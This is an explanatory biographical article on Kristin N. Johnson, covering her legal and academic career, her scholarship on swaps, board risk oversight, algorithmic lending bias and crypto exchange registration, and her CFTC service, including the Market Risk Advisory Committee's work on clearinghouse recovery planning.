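# Kristin N. Johnson, law professor and CFTC commissioner

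## Education, legal practice and three law faculties

Kristin N. Johnson is an American scholar of financial regulation and a professor at the George Washington University Law School in Washington, DC. From March 2022 to September 2025 she served on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates U.S. derivatives markets. Before that she taught law for more than a decade, after working in corporate law and banking.

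### Derivatives, clearinghouses and systemic risk

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil, wheat, a stock index or an interest rate. Neither side has to own the thing itself. The main kinds are futures, options and swaps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025). A future is an agreement to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to do so.

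In a swap, two parties exchange different streams of payments over a period. For example, a company with a floating-rate loan might agree to pay a bank a fixed 4% a year on $10 million and receive the floating rate in return. If the floating rate comes to 5% that year, the bank owes the company the difference, $100,000. The $10 million, called the "notional" amount, is used only to calculate the payments and never changes hands. Privately negotiated derivatives, mostly swaps, had a notional value of $730 trillion worldwide in June 2024, which likewise isn't the amount the parties owed each other. Nearly 80% of it was in interest rate contracts.

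Futures are older and began with farming. Suppose that in April a wheat farmer expects to harvest 5,000 bushels in September and would be content with $6 a bushel. The farmer sells one September futures contract for 5,000 bushels at $6. If wheat has dropped to $5 by harvest, the crop brings in only $25,000, but the contract gains $5,000 because its price is $1 a bushel above the market. If wheat has risen to $7, the crop brings in $35,000 and the contract loses $5,000. Either way the farmer ends up with $30,000, less fees, having given up a possible windfall for protection against a fall in price. This assumes that the local grain elevator pays the same price as the exchange, which is only roughly true in practice.

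Economists call this hedging. Airlines hedge against changes in jet fuel prices, and cities and pension funds hedge too. The other party to the trade may be a miller with the opposite worry, or a speculator who has no interest in wheat but thinks the price will go up. Whether speculators make prices more volatile or make markets easier to trade in is an old dispute, and the Congressional Research Service does not settle it.

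The farmer does not need to know who the buyer is, because a clearinghouse stands between them and pays if either defaults. To protect itself, it collects collateral, called margin, in cash or safe securities, and issues margin calls for more as losses build up. If wheat goes to $6.50 in June, the farmer's contract has lost $2,500 and the clearinghouse requires that money immediately, although the grain that will cover the loss is still in the field. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 finding by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, that large, unexpected margin calls had pushed some traders from exchanges to private deals, which don't require daily margin.

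Private deals can create systemic risk, the danger that the failure of one firm or market spreads through the financial system. For example, bank A might owe bank B $10 million on one swap while B owes bank C $10 million on another. If A fails, B loses $10 million and may be unable to pay C, which had no dealings with A and may not have known about the first swap. With a clearinghouse between the banks, B's two positions cancel out, and C has a claim on the clearinghouse, which holds A's margin. But the clearinghouse then becomes too important to be allowed to fail.

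Before 2010, most American swaps had no such protection. They traded "over the counter", directly between two parties, with no regulator and no central record. In the 2008 financial crisis, large firms took heavy losses on positions that no one had been monitoring, and other firms could not tell who was exposed to whom. Economists still disagree about the causes of the crisis, but the Congressional Research Service reports that most observers consider these unmeasured exposures a major reason for the panic. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires firms to report all swaps to a database and put many of them through clearinghouses.

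Clearinghouses handled about 16% of interest-rate derivatives at the end of 2007 and about 76% at the end of 2023. In 2021, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the industry's trade group, concluded that clearing had helped keep derivatives markets calmer in the first half of 2020, when the pandemic struck, than in 2008. The association is not neutral about its own market, and central banks also intervened on a huge scale that spring, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

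### The Commission

Congress created the CFTC in 1974. The agency oversees futures, most options and, since Dodd-Frank, most swaps. The larger Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees stock options and swaps tied to securities, and the two agencies share oversight of futures on single stocks. In spot markets, where people buy and sell the asset itself, the CFTC can act against fraud and manipulation but has no general power to write rules for trading. This limit matters most for cryptocurrencies, because the agency can fully regulate bitcoin futures but can act only against fraud and manipulation in sales of bitcoin itself.

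The House and Senate agriculture committees have overseen the CFTC since futures trading was mostly in grain, and they still do, although most of the trading is now financial. Nominees to the agency therefore face questions from farm-state senators. At the hearing on Johnson's nomination, which the Senate Agriculture Committee published as *Nominations of the Honorable Christy Goldsmith Romero, Ms. Kristin N. Johnson* (2023), the questions ranged from cattle prices and lumber futures to digital assets.

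The agency is designed to have five commissioners. The president appoints them and names one as chairman, both with the Senate's consent. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party, according to the CFTC's *Chairman & Commissioners*. One term ends each year. Each term runs even while the seat is empty, so a commissioner who joins late serves only the remainder. For example, the CFTC's *Former Commissioners* shows that Dan Berkovitz joined in September 2018 for a five-year term that had started that April.

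Under the statute, a commissioner whose term has expired may stay until a successor takes over, but not past the end of the next session of Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, applied this rule to Commissioner David Spears in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2001). His term ended on April 15, 2000, during the second session of the 106th Congress, so the next session was the first of the 107th, in 2001. He could therefore stay until Congress adjourned for good that year or, if it never formally did so, until the following session opened in January 2002, as much as 20 months after his term ended. The GAO quoted a court as saying that the limit is meant to make the president and the Senate find a replacement.

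These rules don't guarantee that every seat will be filled. In April 2026 Chairman Michael Selig was the only commissioner, with four seats empty, and House Democrats complained that this defeated the agency's bipartisan structure, as the Washington Examiner reported in *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig vows to continue financial rulemaking despite vacancies* (2026). By December 1 the Senate Agriculture Committee had approved two nominees, Nathan Anonick and Matthew Rowland. If the full Senate confirms both, the commission will grow from one member to three, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Agriculture Committee Advances Two CFTC Nominees as Blockchain Association Urges Confirmation* (2026).

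### From Georgetown to JP Morgan

Johnson took her first degree at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service in Washington. In her 2022 *Opening Statement of Kristin N. Johnson* to the Senate, she recalled becoming "keenly interested in finance" early on and immersing herself in economics courses. The CFTC's *Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* lists a Bachelor of Science with honors but omits the field, and other sources disagree about it. GW Law's *Kristin Johnson* gives international economics, Emory Law gives comparative economics, and Tulane Law School's announcement of her hiring gives comparative political economy. The field seems to have been some form of economics with an international side.

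Her first job was as an analyst in asset management at Goldman Sachs, where she supported the people who ran portfolios for university and charitable endowments, pension plans and healthcare institutions. When she later appeared before senators, they mentioned pension funds among the users of derivatives.

She then studied law at the University of Michigan, where she received the Clara Belfield and Henry Bates International Research Fellowship and joined the staff of the student-edited *Michigan Law Review*. The CFTC and GW Law call her a senior editor of the review, while Emory and a later Tulane page list her as "notes editor", a title usually given to someone who handles articles by students. She may have been both, but she told the Senate only that she had been an editor.

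After law school, Johnson clerked for Judge Joseph A. Greenaway Jr. on the federal district court in New Jersey, a trial court. A clerk spends a year or two researching points of law and helping a judge draft opinions. Tulane's hiring announcement puts Greenaway on the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, but he was promoted to that court later. GW Law, Emory, the American Law Institute's *Kristin N. Johnson* and Tulane's own 2019 article *Law Prof. Johnson addresses legal impact of artificial intelligence at ALI* all place her clerkship at the district court.

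Next came Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, a large New York law firm, where she was a corporate associate in the New York and London offices. By Tulane's account she practiced corporate law for two years. The work was transactional, meaning that she helped clients to make deals and did not argue cases in court. It fell into three areas:

- offerings of shares and bonds, in the United States and abroad, in which she acted for the companies issuing them and for the underwriters, the banks that buy a new issue and sell it on to investors
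- loans and other credit, for lenders and for borrowers
- mergers and acquisitions, for private equity firms and for companies listed on the stock market

From there she moved in-house to JP Morgan as a vice president and assistant general counsel. She was a lawyer for its Treasury Services division, which holds and moves cash for institutions. Her clients inside the bank managed cash for private funds.

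The university and CFTC biographies don't give years for any of these posts. They also don't mention any derivatives work in her time as a practicing lawyer, though deals of this size often involve some. They do show experience with both issuers and underwriters, and with both lenders and borrowers. That record supports what Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia told colleagues when he introduced her at the 2022 hearing, that she had a practical as well as an academic view of banking and securities law.

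### Seton Hall, Tulane and Emory

By April 2010 Johnson was teaching at Seton Hall University School of Law in New Jersey, according to *Guest Blogger* (2010), a Corporate Justice Blog notice welcoming her as a contributor. She may have started earlier. She taught Securities Regulation, on the law of issuing and trading shares and bonds, and Business Associations, the basic American course on partnerships and companies. Both courses followed closely from her work at Simpson Thacher.

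Johnson was on a law faculty while Congress was writing the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law in July 2010. She told the Senate in 2022 that for over a decade her work had focused on how firms and regulators oversee risk, to understand financial crises and protect the economy from them. At Seton Hall she became director of the Program on Regulation, Governance and Risk Management. Before leaving for Tulane, she also held visiting professorships at the University of California, Irvine, the University of Florida, the University of Illinois and Washington and Lee University.

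Tulane, in New Orleans, hired Johnson in the summer of 2018 as the McGlinchey Stafford Professor of Law, an endowed chair. She was one of three professors the school hired from other law faculties that summer, and Tulane described her field as financial risk management and corporate law when it announced the hires. Within about a year she was also associate dean of faculty research. She ran the program on financial market stability at Tulane's Center for Law and the Economy, which brought lawyers together with other departments to study the politics and economics of financial regulation.

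She spent more of her time there on technology. In 2019 she spoke on artificial intelligence and American law at the annual meeting of the American Law Institute, of which she was an elected member. The institute's judges, lawyers and professors draft model statements of the law. The other panelists were Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, and Tom Lue, then general counsel of the AI company DeepMind. Around the same time she helped organize a workshop on emerging technologies with Michigan State University, and that July she testified to Congress on the use of alternative data in lending.

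In January 2021 she moved to Emory University in Atlanta. Emory Law presented the appointment as an expansion of its corporate law program, and Dean Mary Anne Bobinski singled out Johnson's engagement with "emerging policy issues related to corporate law and finance". Her teaching had shifted along with her research, and she now taught a course called Artificial Intelligence and the Law as well as the two she had taught at Seton Hall in 2010. By April she was Asa Griggs Candler Professor of Law, the title on the first page of *Written Testimony of Kristin Johnson* (2021), which she gave to a House subcommittee examining new kinds of bank charter. Several Emory law professors hold chairs of that name. She also shared the post of associate dean for faculty research, a role she had held at Tulane.

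She had been at Emory for about eight months when President Biden nominated her to the CFTC in September 2021.

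## Research on systemic risk, cryptocurrency exchanges and AI in lending

Johnson had published more than a dozen articles and chapters by the time she was nominated. The earliest in GW Law's list of her publications (2025) is a 2003 article on the debate over partners and employees in federal job discrimination law. After the 2008 crisis she wrote about swaps and corporate boards, then about cyberattacks on financial firms, and from 2018 about digital assets and artificial intelligence. A recurring problem in this work is that a firm keeps the profit from a risky activity while other people bear much of the loss.

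### Credit default swaps as a commons

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a debt. Suppose a pension fund owns $10 million of a company's bonds and worries that the company will fail. A bank agrees to protect the fund for five years at a price of 1% a year, or $100,000. If the company survives, the bank keeps the $500,000 the fund has paid. If the company defaults at the end of the five years and its bonds drop to 40 cents on the dollar, the bank pays the fund the $6 million it lost on the bonds.

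As with other derivatives, the buyer doesn't have to own the bonds. Nine hedge funds that owned none could buy the same protection from the same bank. The bank would then collect $1 million a year, but a default would cost it $60 million, ten times what the one buyer who owned bonds had lost. McCall recounted in *Gambling on Our Financial Future* (2015) that Eric Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent, blamed the 2008 crisis on unregulated betting by people who didn't own the assets.

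In *Things Fall Apart* (2011), Johnson used the credit default swap market as a case study. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had debts of about $613 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. Days later the insurer AIG, which had a $526 billion portfolio of credit default swaps, nearly failed, and federal aid to it eventually passed $185 billion. Traders had seen trouble coming. Johnson cites research that found that the yearly price of protection on Lehman's debt had jumped by 0.56 percentage points, or $56,000 on $10 million of bonds. Because the swaps carried useful information, she did not want to abolish them. But in the over-the-counter market, buyers couldn't see how much protection a seller had already promised to others.

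Her argument starts from a parable Garrett Hardin published in 1968. Twenty herders share a pasture. Say an extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $200 of damage to the grass, or $10 per herder. The owner still gains $90, so everyone keeps adding cows until the pasture is bare.

Johnson argued that financial markets are a commons. Any qualified firm can enter, nobody can easily shut the others out, and many can use the markets at once. They are also infrastructure, like roads, because farms, hospitals and shops all depend on them for loans and payments. A firm that sells swaps keeps the yearly fees, but if it can't pay after a default, its customers, their creditors and finally the taxpayer share the loss.

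Johnson weakens the analogy by calling the pasture "nonrival", meaning that one herder's use leaves no less for the others. Hardin's story only works because the grass runs out, so something has to run out in the swap market too. The best candidate is probably the financial system's capacity to absorb losses, which each seller uses without paying for it, and her argument holds up if read that way.

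The usual remedies for an overused commons are to leave it alone, divide it into private property or put an outside authority in charge. Johnson thought all three had failed in the swap market. Deregulation had let the market grow rapidly, and private efforts had made it more orderly but had not made anyone accountable. She considered the Dodd-Frank Act's reporting and clearing rules an improvement but too rigid to deal with dangers that nobody had yet spotted.

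She preferred a fourth approach, drawn from scholars such as Elinor Ostrom, who had studied how people sharing a resource make and keep their own rules. For the swap market, she favored a self-regulatory organization, registered with the federal government, that could change its rules quickly as new risks appeared. Stockbrokers already have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority.

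The problem is that firms that profit from selling too much protection would help write the rules against it. Federal registration partly addresses this by leaving the government some control. Johnson later acknowledged the difficulty in *Decentralized Finance* (2021), her article on cryptocurrency exchanges, writing that self-regulation "is not a panacea" and that firms' incentives may not match regulators' goals.

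Other scholars shared her doubts about Dodd-Frank but not her remedy. McCall thought that state common law, which judges develop case by case, would prevent another collapse better than federal regulation. *Clearinghouse Hope or Hype?* questions whether compulsory clearing contains systemic risk, and points out that regulators could collect information and monitor traders without a clearinghouse. Johnson was also judging Dodd-Frank early, within about a year of its passage.

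### Directors' duty to oversee risk

In a companion article, *Addressing Gaps in the Dodd-Frank Act* (2011), Johnson examined the boards of the firms that had taken these risks. Most public companies pay their directors partly in shares, which discourages laziness and theft but also gives directors a reason to favor bets that raise the share price now and endanger the firm later. Citigroup, for example, earned large fees by making home loans and repackaging them as securities, and by the fall of 2007 it was heavily exposed to the mortgage market.

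Boards also relied on statistical models that they didn't fully understand. The most popular, Value-at-Risk, uses past prices to estimate how much a portfolio might lose. If a bank's one-day figure is $50 million at 99% confidence, the bank should expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. The figure doesn't show how much more, and it can be badly wrong if markets stop behaving as they did in the past.

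Shareholders who sue over such failures rarely succeed in Delaware, whose company law most other states follow. According to American Banker's *Beware of Expanded Board Fiduciary Duties*, they must show that the board "utterly failed" to set up a reporting system, or that it had one and consciously ignored the red flags. Johnson considered this standard far too lenient for a firm whose collapse could bring down others. She expected little from the states, which have long competed for companies by going easy on managers.

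Dodd-Frank did not fill the gap, in her view. It gave shareholders a vote on executives' pay, but only an advisory one, and British experience suggested that they would nearly always approve. It required independent directors on pay committees, which the New York Stock Exchange already did. None of this touched the way boards actually reach decisions. Drawing on behavioral research, Johnson described four biases:

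- commitment bias, the tendency to stick with a course already chosen
- confirmation bias, which leads people to overlook evidence against their earlier conclusions
- overconfidence in the group or its leaders
- structural bias, the difficulty of judging people one knows objectively

A board that had approved a profitable mortgage business in 2005 would be prone to all of these biases by 2007. Johnson wanted federal and state regulators, self-regulatory organizations and companies' own charters to take the biases into account. In a paper dated March 2011, she called such reforms "process-oriented" because they deal with how a company is organized and how its people behave.

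Opponents of federal rules in this area, including the law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Roberta Romano, think the states should govern a company's internal affairs. Johnson replied that when a large bank fails, the losses spread beyond the company. A more practical objection, which American Banker sets out, is that wider duties would expose directors to liability for honest misjudgments and push them into doing the managers' job. This is a real drawback, and her account of group bias makes it harder to avoid, because directors can be biased and still act honestly.

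The law has since moved a little in her direction. Mayer Brown's *Five Steps for Directors to Consider About Risk Governance* (2023) reports that courts have let some oversight suits against directors go forward. By 2013, however, Johnson had grown more doubtful about boards. In *Macroprudential Regulation*, published that year, she suggested that the culture of financial institutions may make their boards worse at governing than other boards, which would be a problem for any reform that relies on these boards to watch for systemic risk.

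### Alternative data and bias in lending

Johnson wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Bias in Finance* (2019) with Pasquale and Chapman, two colleagues from the University of Maryland's law school. The essay reports that 8.4 million American households had no bank account in 2017, and another 24.2 million had one but also used services outside the banking system, such as check cashers and payday lenders. Many such people have little or no record of borrowing, so lenders can learn almost nothing about them from a conventional credit score. Some fintech firms proposed to judge them by "alternative data" instead, such as bill payments, shopping habits or social media activity. Johnson testified at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on the same subject in July 2019.

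Johnson and colleagues accepted that learning algorithms can improve estimates of who will default. For example, a conventional lender has no loan history by which to judge a woman who has never borrowed, even if she has paid her rent and phone bill on time for five years. An algorithm trained on the records of thousands of earlier borrowers may approve her because people in those records who paid their phone bills also tended to repay loans. The algorithm also reduces the lender's paperwork.

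The same training can reproduce discrimination. Developers split the past data into a training set, from which the algorithm derives its rules, a validation set for adjusting them and a test set for checking how well they predict. A rule can pass these checks and still reflect how lenders used to treat people. For example, lenders may have made a large number of payday loans in one neighborhood, charging $30 to borrow $200 for two weeks, an annual rate of almost 400%. Many borrowers there will have defaulted, in part because the loans were so expensive. The algorithm then treats an address in that neighborhood as a warning sign, and it may turn down the woman with the perfect phone record.

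Deleting race from the data doesn't solve this, because in a segregated city a person's address serves as a proxy for race. Johnson and colleagues gave the example of Amazon, whose same-day delivery service had left out predominantly black ZIP codes. They also raised the problem of inaccurate data, citing a 2004 study that found errors in 79% of credit reports, and in 25% errors serious enough to cause a refusal of credit.

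The first safeguard Johnson and her two co-authors proposed was explainability, meaning that a lender should be able to show why its model reached a decision, so that regulators can find hidden bias and apply the discrimination laws. They also wanted regulators to limit, and in some cases ban, learning algorithms in consumer credit. Federal and state authorities would agree on minimum standards, and states could respond to new threats on their own. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau might set those standards, though Johnson and her co-authors worried about how vigorously it would enforce them.

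Johnson and colleagues devote much of the essay to criticizing a 2018 decision by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, to offer national charters to fintech firms that don't take deposits. Such a charter could exempt a firm from state caps on interest rates. The OCC argued that national rules would be more consistent, and supporters feared that states would otherwise compete for fintech firms by offering lax rules. Johnson and colleagues answered that federal agencies had also overridden state consumer laws before the 2008 crisis, with disastrous results, and that these agencies lacked the staff to take the states' place.

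Since the essay made these arguments in 2019, federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. In *Lacewell v. OCC* (2021), a federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of New York's challenge to the charters because the state had not yet suffered any harm. The court did not decide whether the OCC has the power to grant them. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" rules, which forbid practices that look neutral but fall harder on a protected group. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to drop such claims from its equal-credit regulation. These rules were the best suited to discrimination by algorithms because they do not require proof of intent, which nobody can show in an algorithm. State attorneys general can still enforce valid state lending laws against national banks under *Cuomo v. Clearing House*, a 2009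 Supreme Court decision on which the essay relied.

Johnson and colleagues thought that automated lending might just shift bias from loan officers to programmers, while its defenders argue that a computer has no prejudice to act on. Johnson and colleagues are persuasive on this point, but less so in proposing that regulators ban some algorithms, because they don't specify which ones. A broad ban would send applicants with no credit history back to lenders who can't assess them.

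Johnson has also been working with the legal scholar Carla Reyes on two books about AI and law, a research handbook for Cambridge University Press and a casebook for Aspen. As of August 2025, GW Law still listed both as forthcoming.

### Registering cryptocurrency exchanges

In *Decentralized Finance*, Johnson argued that cryptocurrency trading still mostly depended on intermediaries. Platforms that called themselves decentralized often matched orders centrally or relied on ordinary financial firms to complete trades. Cryptocurrency's developers had hoped that buyers and sellers would deal directly with each other, using a blockchain, a transaction record shared by many computers, instead of banks, brokers and exchanges.

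Her main example is Bitfinex, one of the largest exchanges. After Wells Fargo began blocking its wire transfers in April 2017, the exchange turned to a bank in Puerto Rico, which was heading for bankruptcy by October 2018. Bitfinex transferred $850 million to Crypto Capital, a payment company in Panama, and later announced that the money had vanished. Polish authorities arrested Crypto Capital's president over money laundering. By then hackers had also stolen hundreds of millions of dollars of customers' assets from Bitfinex. The CFTC had fined the exchange only $75,000 in 2016, partly for failing to register.

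According to Johnson, none of the roughly 300 platforms then trading cryptocurrencies had the approval it needed to operate as an exchange. Regulators had concentrated on initial coin offerings, in which a developer sells a new cryptocurrency to the public. The SEC treats such a coin as a security if buyers put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from other people's efforts. The seller must then register the offering and disclose the risks. Disclosure at the first sale does little to protect someone who buys the coin a year later on a platform that loses its customers' money. That customer also has few ways to check the platform beforehand.

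Deciding who should regulate the platforms was harder. One company might act as broker, exchange and clearinghouse at once, and might shed some of these roles as its software improved. Johnson called such firms "dynamic intermediaries" and proposed that they begin by naming their own regulator, a process she called self-designation. It would work as follows:

1. The platform files a form with the agency that it believes should supervise it. It may list several agencies but has to choose one as its primary regulator.
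2. An innovation office at that agency reviews the form. Meanwhile the platform may operate on the assumption that the agency will accept it.
3. If the agency refuses, it issues a formal notice, and the platform has ninety days to apply to another.
4. A platform that believes no agency has authority over it files with the Treasury's Office of Financial Research and explains why.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which includes the heads of the main federal financial regulators, would coordinate the agencies and try to prevent disputes over jurisdiction. Platforms could amend their filings as they changed. The SEC would also learn of coin offerings that it might otherwise miss, and a seller who had misread the law would get a chance to register before facing penalties.

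The plan is generous to the platforms. If a platform names the CFTC on March 1 and the agency turns it down on June 1, the platform has until August 30 to try the SEC, and presumably keeps trading throughout. Johnson accepted some of this risk because regulators would at least learn who was in the market, how large they were and what they sold.

She modeled the idea on self-certification, the CFTC procedure that lets an exchange list a new contract by certifying that the contract complies with the law. The exchange sends the agency the contract's rules and a short explanation of how they comply. Unless the agency finds a violation, trading can begin after one full business day, and the exchange doesn't have to seek public comment. The exchange can request approval in advance instead, but that takes longer.

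On December 1, 2017, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the CBOE Futures Exchange used the procedure for the first bitcoin futures, after showing draft terms to regulators' staff. Walt Lukken, head of the Futures Industry Association, a trade group, complained that a one-day process had left no time for public discussion of margin levels and trading limits. These mattered to the association's clearing members, who contribute to the funds that cover a default. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then the CFTC's chairman, promised closer review but defended the procedure, saying Congress had designed it to keep cautious regulators from blocking new products. Johnson thought the procedure had worked moderately well and would improve with experience, though as a commissioner in 2025 she criticized its use for event contracts, which pay according to whether something happens.

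The model fits her plan only loosely, because an exchange that certifies a contract is already under the CFTC's supervision and could lose its license, whereas a crypto platform naming its regulator may never have dealt with one. Johnson acknowledged that the process depends heavily on firms' willingness to cooperate, and that some developers had gone into cryptocurrency precisely to profit from gaps in the rules.

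Jennifer Schulp and Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a more basic objection in *DeFi Must Be Defended* (2022). Their paper criticized a Senate bill that would have required crypto trading platforms to register with the CFTC. They borrowed Johnson's phrase "intermediary risks" for the danger that middlemen mishandle customers' assets or information, and argued that rules against those risks make no sense for software without middlemen. For example, the bill would have required platforms to keep customers' property safe, but users of a truly decentralized exchange hold their own tokens. It would also have required a chief compliance officer, which would mean adding a manager to a set of self-executing programs that had none.

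This argument is strong against the bill but weaker against Johnson's plan, which would only require a platform with no intermediaries to file a form and explain its status. Schulp and Solowey wanted registration to be strictly voluntary for decentralized exchanges, but conceded that a company running the website people use to reach such an exchange can act as a middleman if it promises users more than the code delivers. Someone has to check which platforms do this, and under a voluntary system those with something to hide could choose not to register.

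## Confirmation to the CFTC and the Market Risk Advisory Committee

President Biden announced Johnson's nomination on September 13, 2021. In the same announcement, he put forward Rostin Behnam, the CFTC's acting chairman, to lead the agency permanently and Christy Goldsmith Romero, a federal inspector general, for another seat (White House, *President Biden Announces 10 Key Nominations*, 2021). Schroeder reported for Reuters that day that Johnson would preserve the Democratic majority on the Commission.

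### The hearing and the vote

Johnson appeared before the Senate Agriculture Committee on March 2, 2022, with Goldsmith Romero and two Republican nominees: Summer Mersinger, chief of staff to a CFTC commissioner, and Caroline Pham, a managing director at Citigroup.

Six of the seven senators who asked questions raised cryptocurrency. All four nominees agreed that federal oversight of the spot market in digital assets was too weak and that the CFTC was well placed to provide it. Senator John Boozman of Arkansas then asked whether the agency should publish a list of the cryptocurrencies it considers commodities, beyond bitcoin and ether. Johnson wanted "clear and effective guidelines" but did not commit to a list. She pointed out how much these assets differ and suggested roundtables with the industry and others. She did not mention her own plan, under which each trading platform would name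 its regulator.

Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio compared crypto with over-the-counter derivatives, whose defenders had also warned that regulation would make the country less competitive. Johnson replied by citing Brooksley Born, a former CFTC chair who had asked whether the agency should study the credit derivatives market. She said regulators' mistakes often hurt families with little money. Boozman had heard from farm groups that the agency was punishing minor, accidental violations, and he asked the nominees to help firms fix these instead. Johnson agreed, but added that she strongly believed in "robust enforcement", according to the transcript published by the Senate Agriculture Committee.

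No senator asked about AI. In her written testimony, however, Johnson listed algorithmic trading and "sophisticated artificial intelligence" with blockchain and cloud computing among the technologies that could make markets cheaper and more open. She also named the worries that came with them:

- more frequent and more sophisticated cyberattacks
- a lack of protection for customers
- poor visibility into prices and market infrastructure
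- phone apps that let ordinary people make complex trades with borrowed money in seconds

The Senate confirmed all four nominees on March 28 by voice vote, The Seam's *CFTC Commissioners Confirmed* reported, so "unanimous" means that no senator objected, not that every senator voted yes. The Commission had been down to two members, according to Patel in *Senate Confirms Four CFTC Commissioners*, and the new commissioners brought it back to five. It was the first time four women had served on the Commission together. Johnson took the oath on March 30.

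Johnson's term was to last only three years and two weeks because she took over the seat almost two years into a five-year term. The White House's *Nominations Sent to the Senate* (2022) records her nomination that January for "a term expiring April 13, 2025" in the seat of Brian Quintenz, whose term had ended in April 2020. President Trump had nominated Robert Bowes for the seat in August 2020, in the White House's *Nomination Sent to the Senate*, but Bowes never joined the Commission.

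### How the advisory committee works

In May 2022 Johnson succeeded Behnam as sponsor of the Market Risk Advisory Committee (MRAC). In an interview with Ashmore in *Senate unanimously confirms Johnson as CFTC commissioner*, she said she had chosen the committee herself. It suited her, as she had spent her career on the oversight of risk. MRAC advises the Commission on systemic risk and on changes in how derivatives markets work. By 2024 it had four subcommittees, on climate, clearinghouses, market structure and the future of finance.

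The CFTC's *Renewal Charter of the Market Risk Advisory Committee*, from April 2024, allows roughly 18 to 37 members from exchanges, clearinghouses, brokers, asset managers, companies that use derivatives, universities and public-interest groups. The Commission appoints them and can remove them, but doesn't pay them or cover their travel. Most represent their organizations. Others serve as independent experts, who must be free of conflicts of interest and can't be registered lobbyists.

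The sponsor picks the chair, unless a majority of the commissioners objects, and makes sure the committee's advice reaches the Commission. A CFTC employee draws up each agenda and must attend every meeting. Under Johnson, that employee was her chief counsel, Tamika Bent, so Johnson presumably had a good deal of influence over what the committee discussed, though she had no vote on what it recommended.

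A proposal usually starts with a few members of a subcommittee. If the subcommittee adopts it by a simple majority, it goes to the full committee, because a subcommittee may not send advice directly to the Commission. The full committee must discuss the proposal and can then adopt it, again by a simple majority. Any dissenting views go to the Commission along with the recommendation. The Commission alone decides whether and how to act on it.

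Most of the committee's members work in the industry that the CFTC regulates. Of the 29 members who attended the April 9, 2024, meeting, two came from public-interest groups and one from a university. The chair, Alicia Crighton, also chaired the board of the Futures Industry Association. The members' conflict of interest is less dangerous here than in the self-regulatory body that Johnson once proposed for the swap market, because the committee can only make recommendations.

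### Planning for the failure of a clearinghouse

The committee's work on clearinghouses shows how far a recommendation can advance. If a bank defaults owing a clearinghouse $300 million and has posted $200 million in margin, the clearinghouse has to cover the other $100 million from its own money and a fund its members pay into. It can also lose money when nobody defaults, for example if hackers steal from it or a bank that holds its cash collapses.

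Since 2013 the CFTC has required the most important clearinghouses to keep a recovery plan for surviving such losses and a wind-down plan for closing in an orderly way if they can't. Its staff issued guidance on the plans' contents in 2016, but the guidance wasn't binding, so in June 2023 the Commission proposed turning some of it into a rule, published that July as *Derivatives Clearing Organizations Recovery and Orderly Wind-Down Plans; Information for Resolution Planning* (2023). The Commission also proposed requiring wind-down plans from all other clearinghouses. Johnson (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson in Support of Proposed Rulemaking*, backed the proposal because a clearinghouse's troubles can spread to its members. Mersinger (2023), in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Summer Mersinger Regarding CFTC Open Meeting*, dissented.

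An MRAC group of clearinghouse executives, brokers, investors and academics then worked out advice on the final rule. Alessandro Cocco, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago official on loan to the Treasury, presented it to the full committee on April 9, 2024. Johnson (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson*, listed the main recommendations:

- The CFTC should run stress tests on all clearinghouses and publish the results in suitable detail. Some should be "reverse" tests. An ordinary test might ask what happens if wheat falls 20% in a day, while a reverse test starts with a clearinghouse that has run out of money and works back to what could have caused it.
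- Clearinghouses should plan for "extreme but plausible" events.
- Small clearinghouses, like large ones, should plan for losses that don't come from a default.
- Regulators should set up a task force on moving customers' trades and collateral from a failed broker to a healthy one.

The group's brokers, investors and academics wanted stress tests at least once a year, but its clearinghouses wanted CFTC staff to decide how often to run the reverse stress tests. The clearinghouses also saw no need for a second task force, with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), because they thought the two agencies already coordinated well enough.

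Elizabeth King of Intercontinental Exchange, which runs six clearinghouses, supported the recommendations but warned against overly prescriptive rules. She argued that clearinghouses have different members and products, so a fixed list of scenarios could distract each one from its most important risks. That is a fair objection to a list that is too long or too rigid. But a clearinghouse has a reason to leave out scenarios that would be expensive to prepare for, and it could still add its own to a short compulsory list. Cantrell Dumas of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thought that small clearinghouses needed wind-down plans too.

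The committee adopted the recommendations by 24 votes to none, with three abstentions, according to the CFTC's *Minutes of the April 9, 2024 Meeting* (2024). The abstainers were from the Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation, Fidelity and the trading firm Virtu.

A second report that day met more opposition. In it, another subcommittee found that the number of futures brokers had fallen by 69% in about 20 years, and that the top ten now held more than 80% of customers' funds. If a large broker fails, its customers may struggle to find another with room for them. The subcommittee thought that tougher capital rules might be one cause of the decline. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that it had shown only a correlation, and said he would have to vote against any report that blamed regulation. The committee adopted the report by 24 votes to two, with one abstention.

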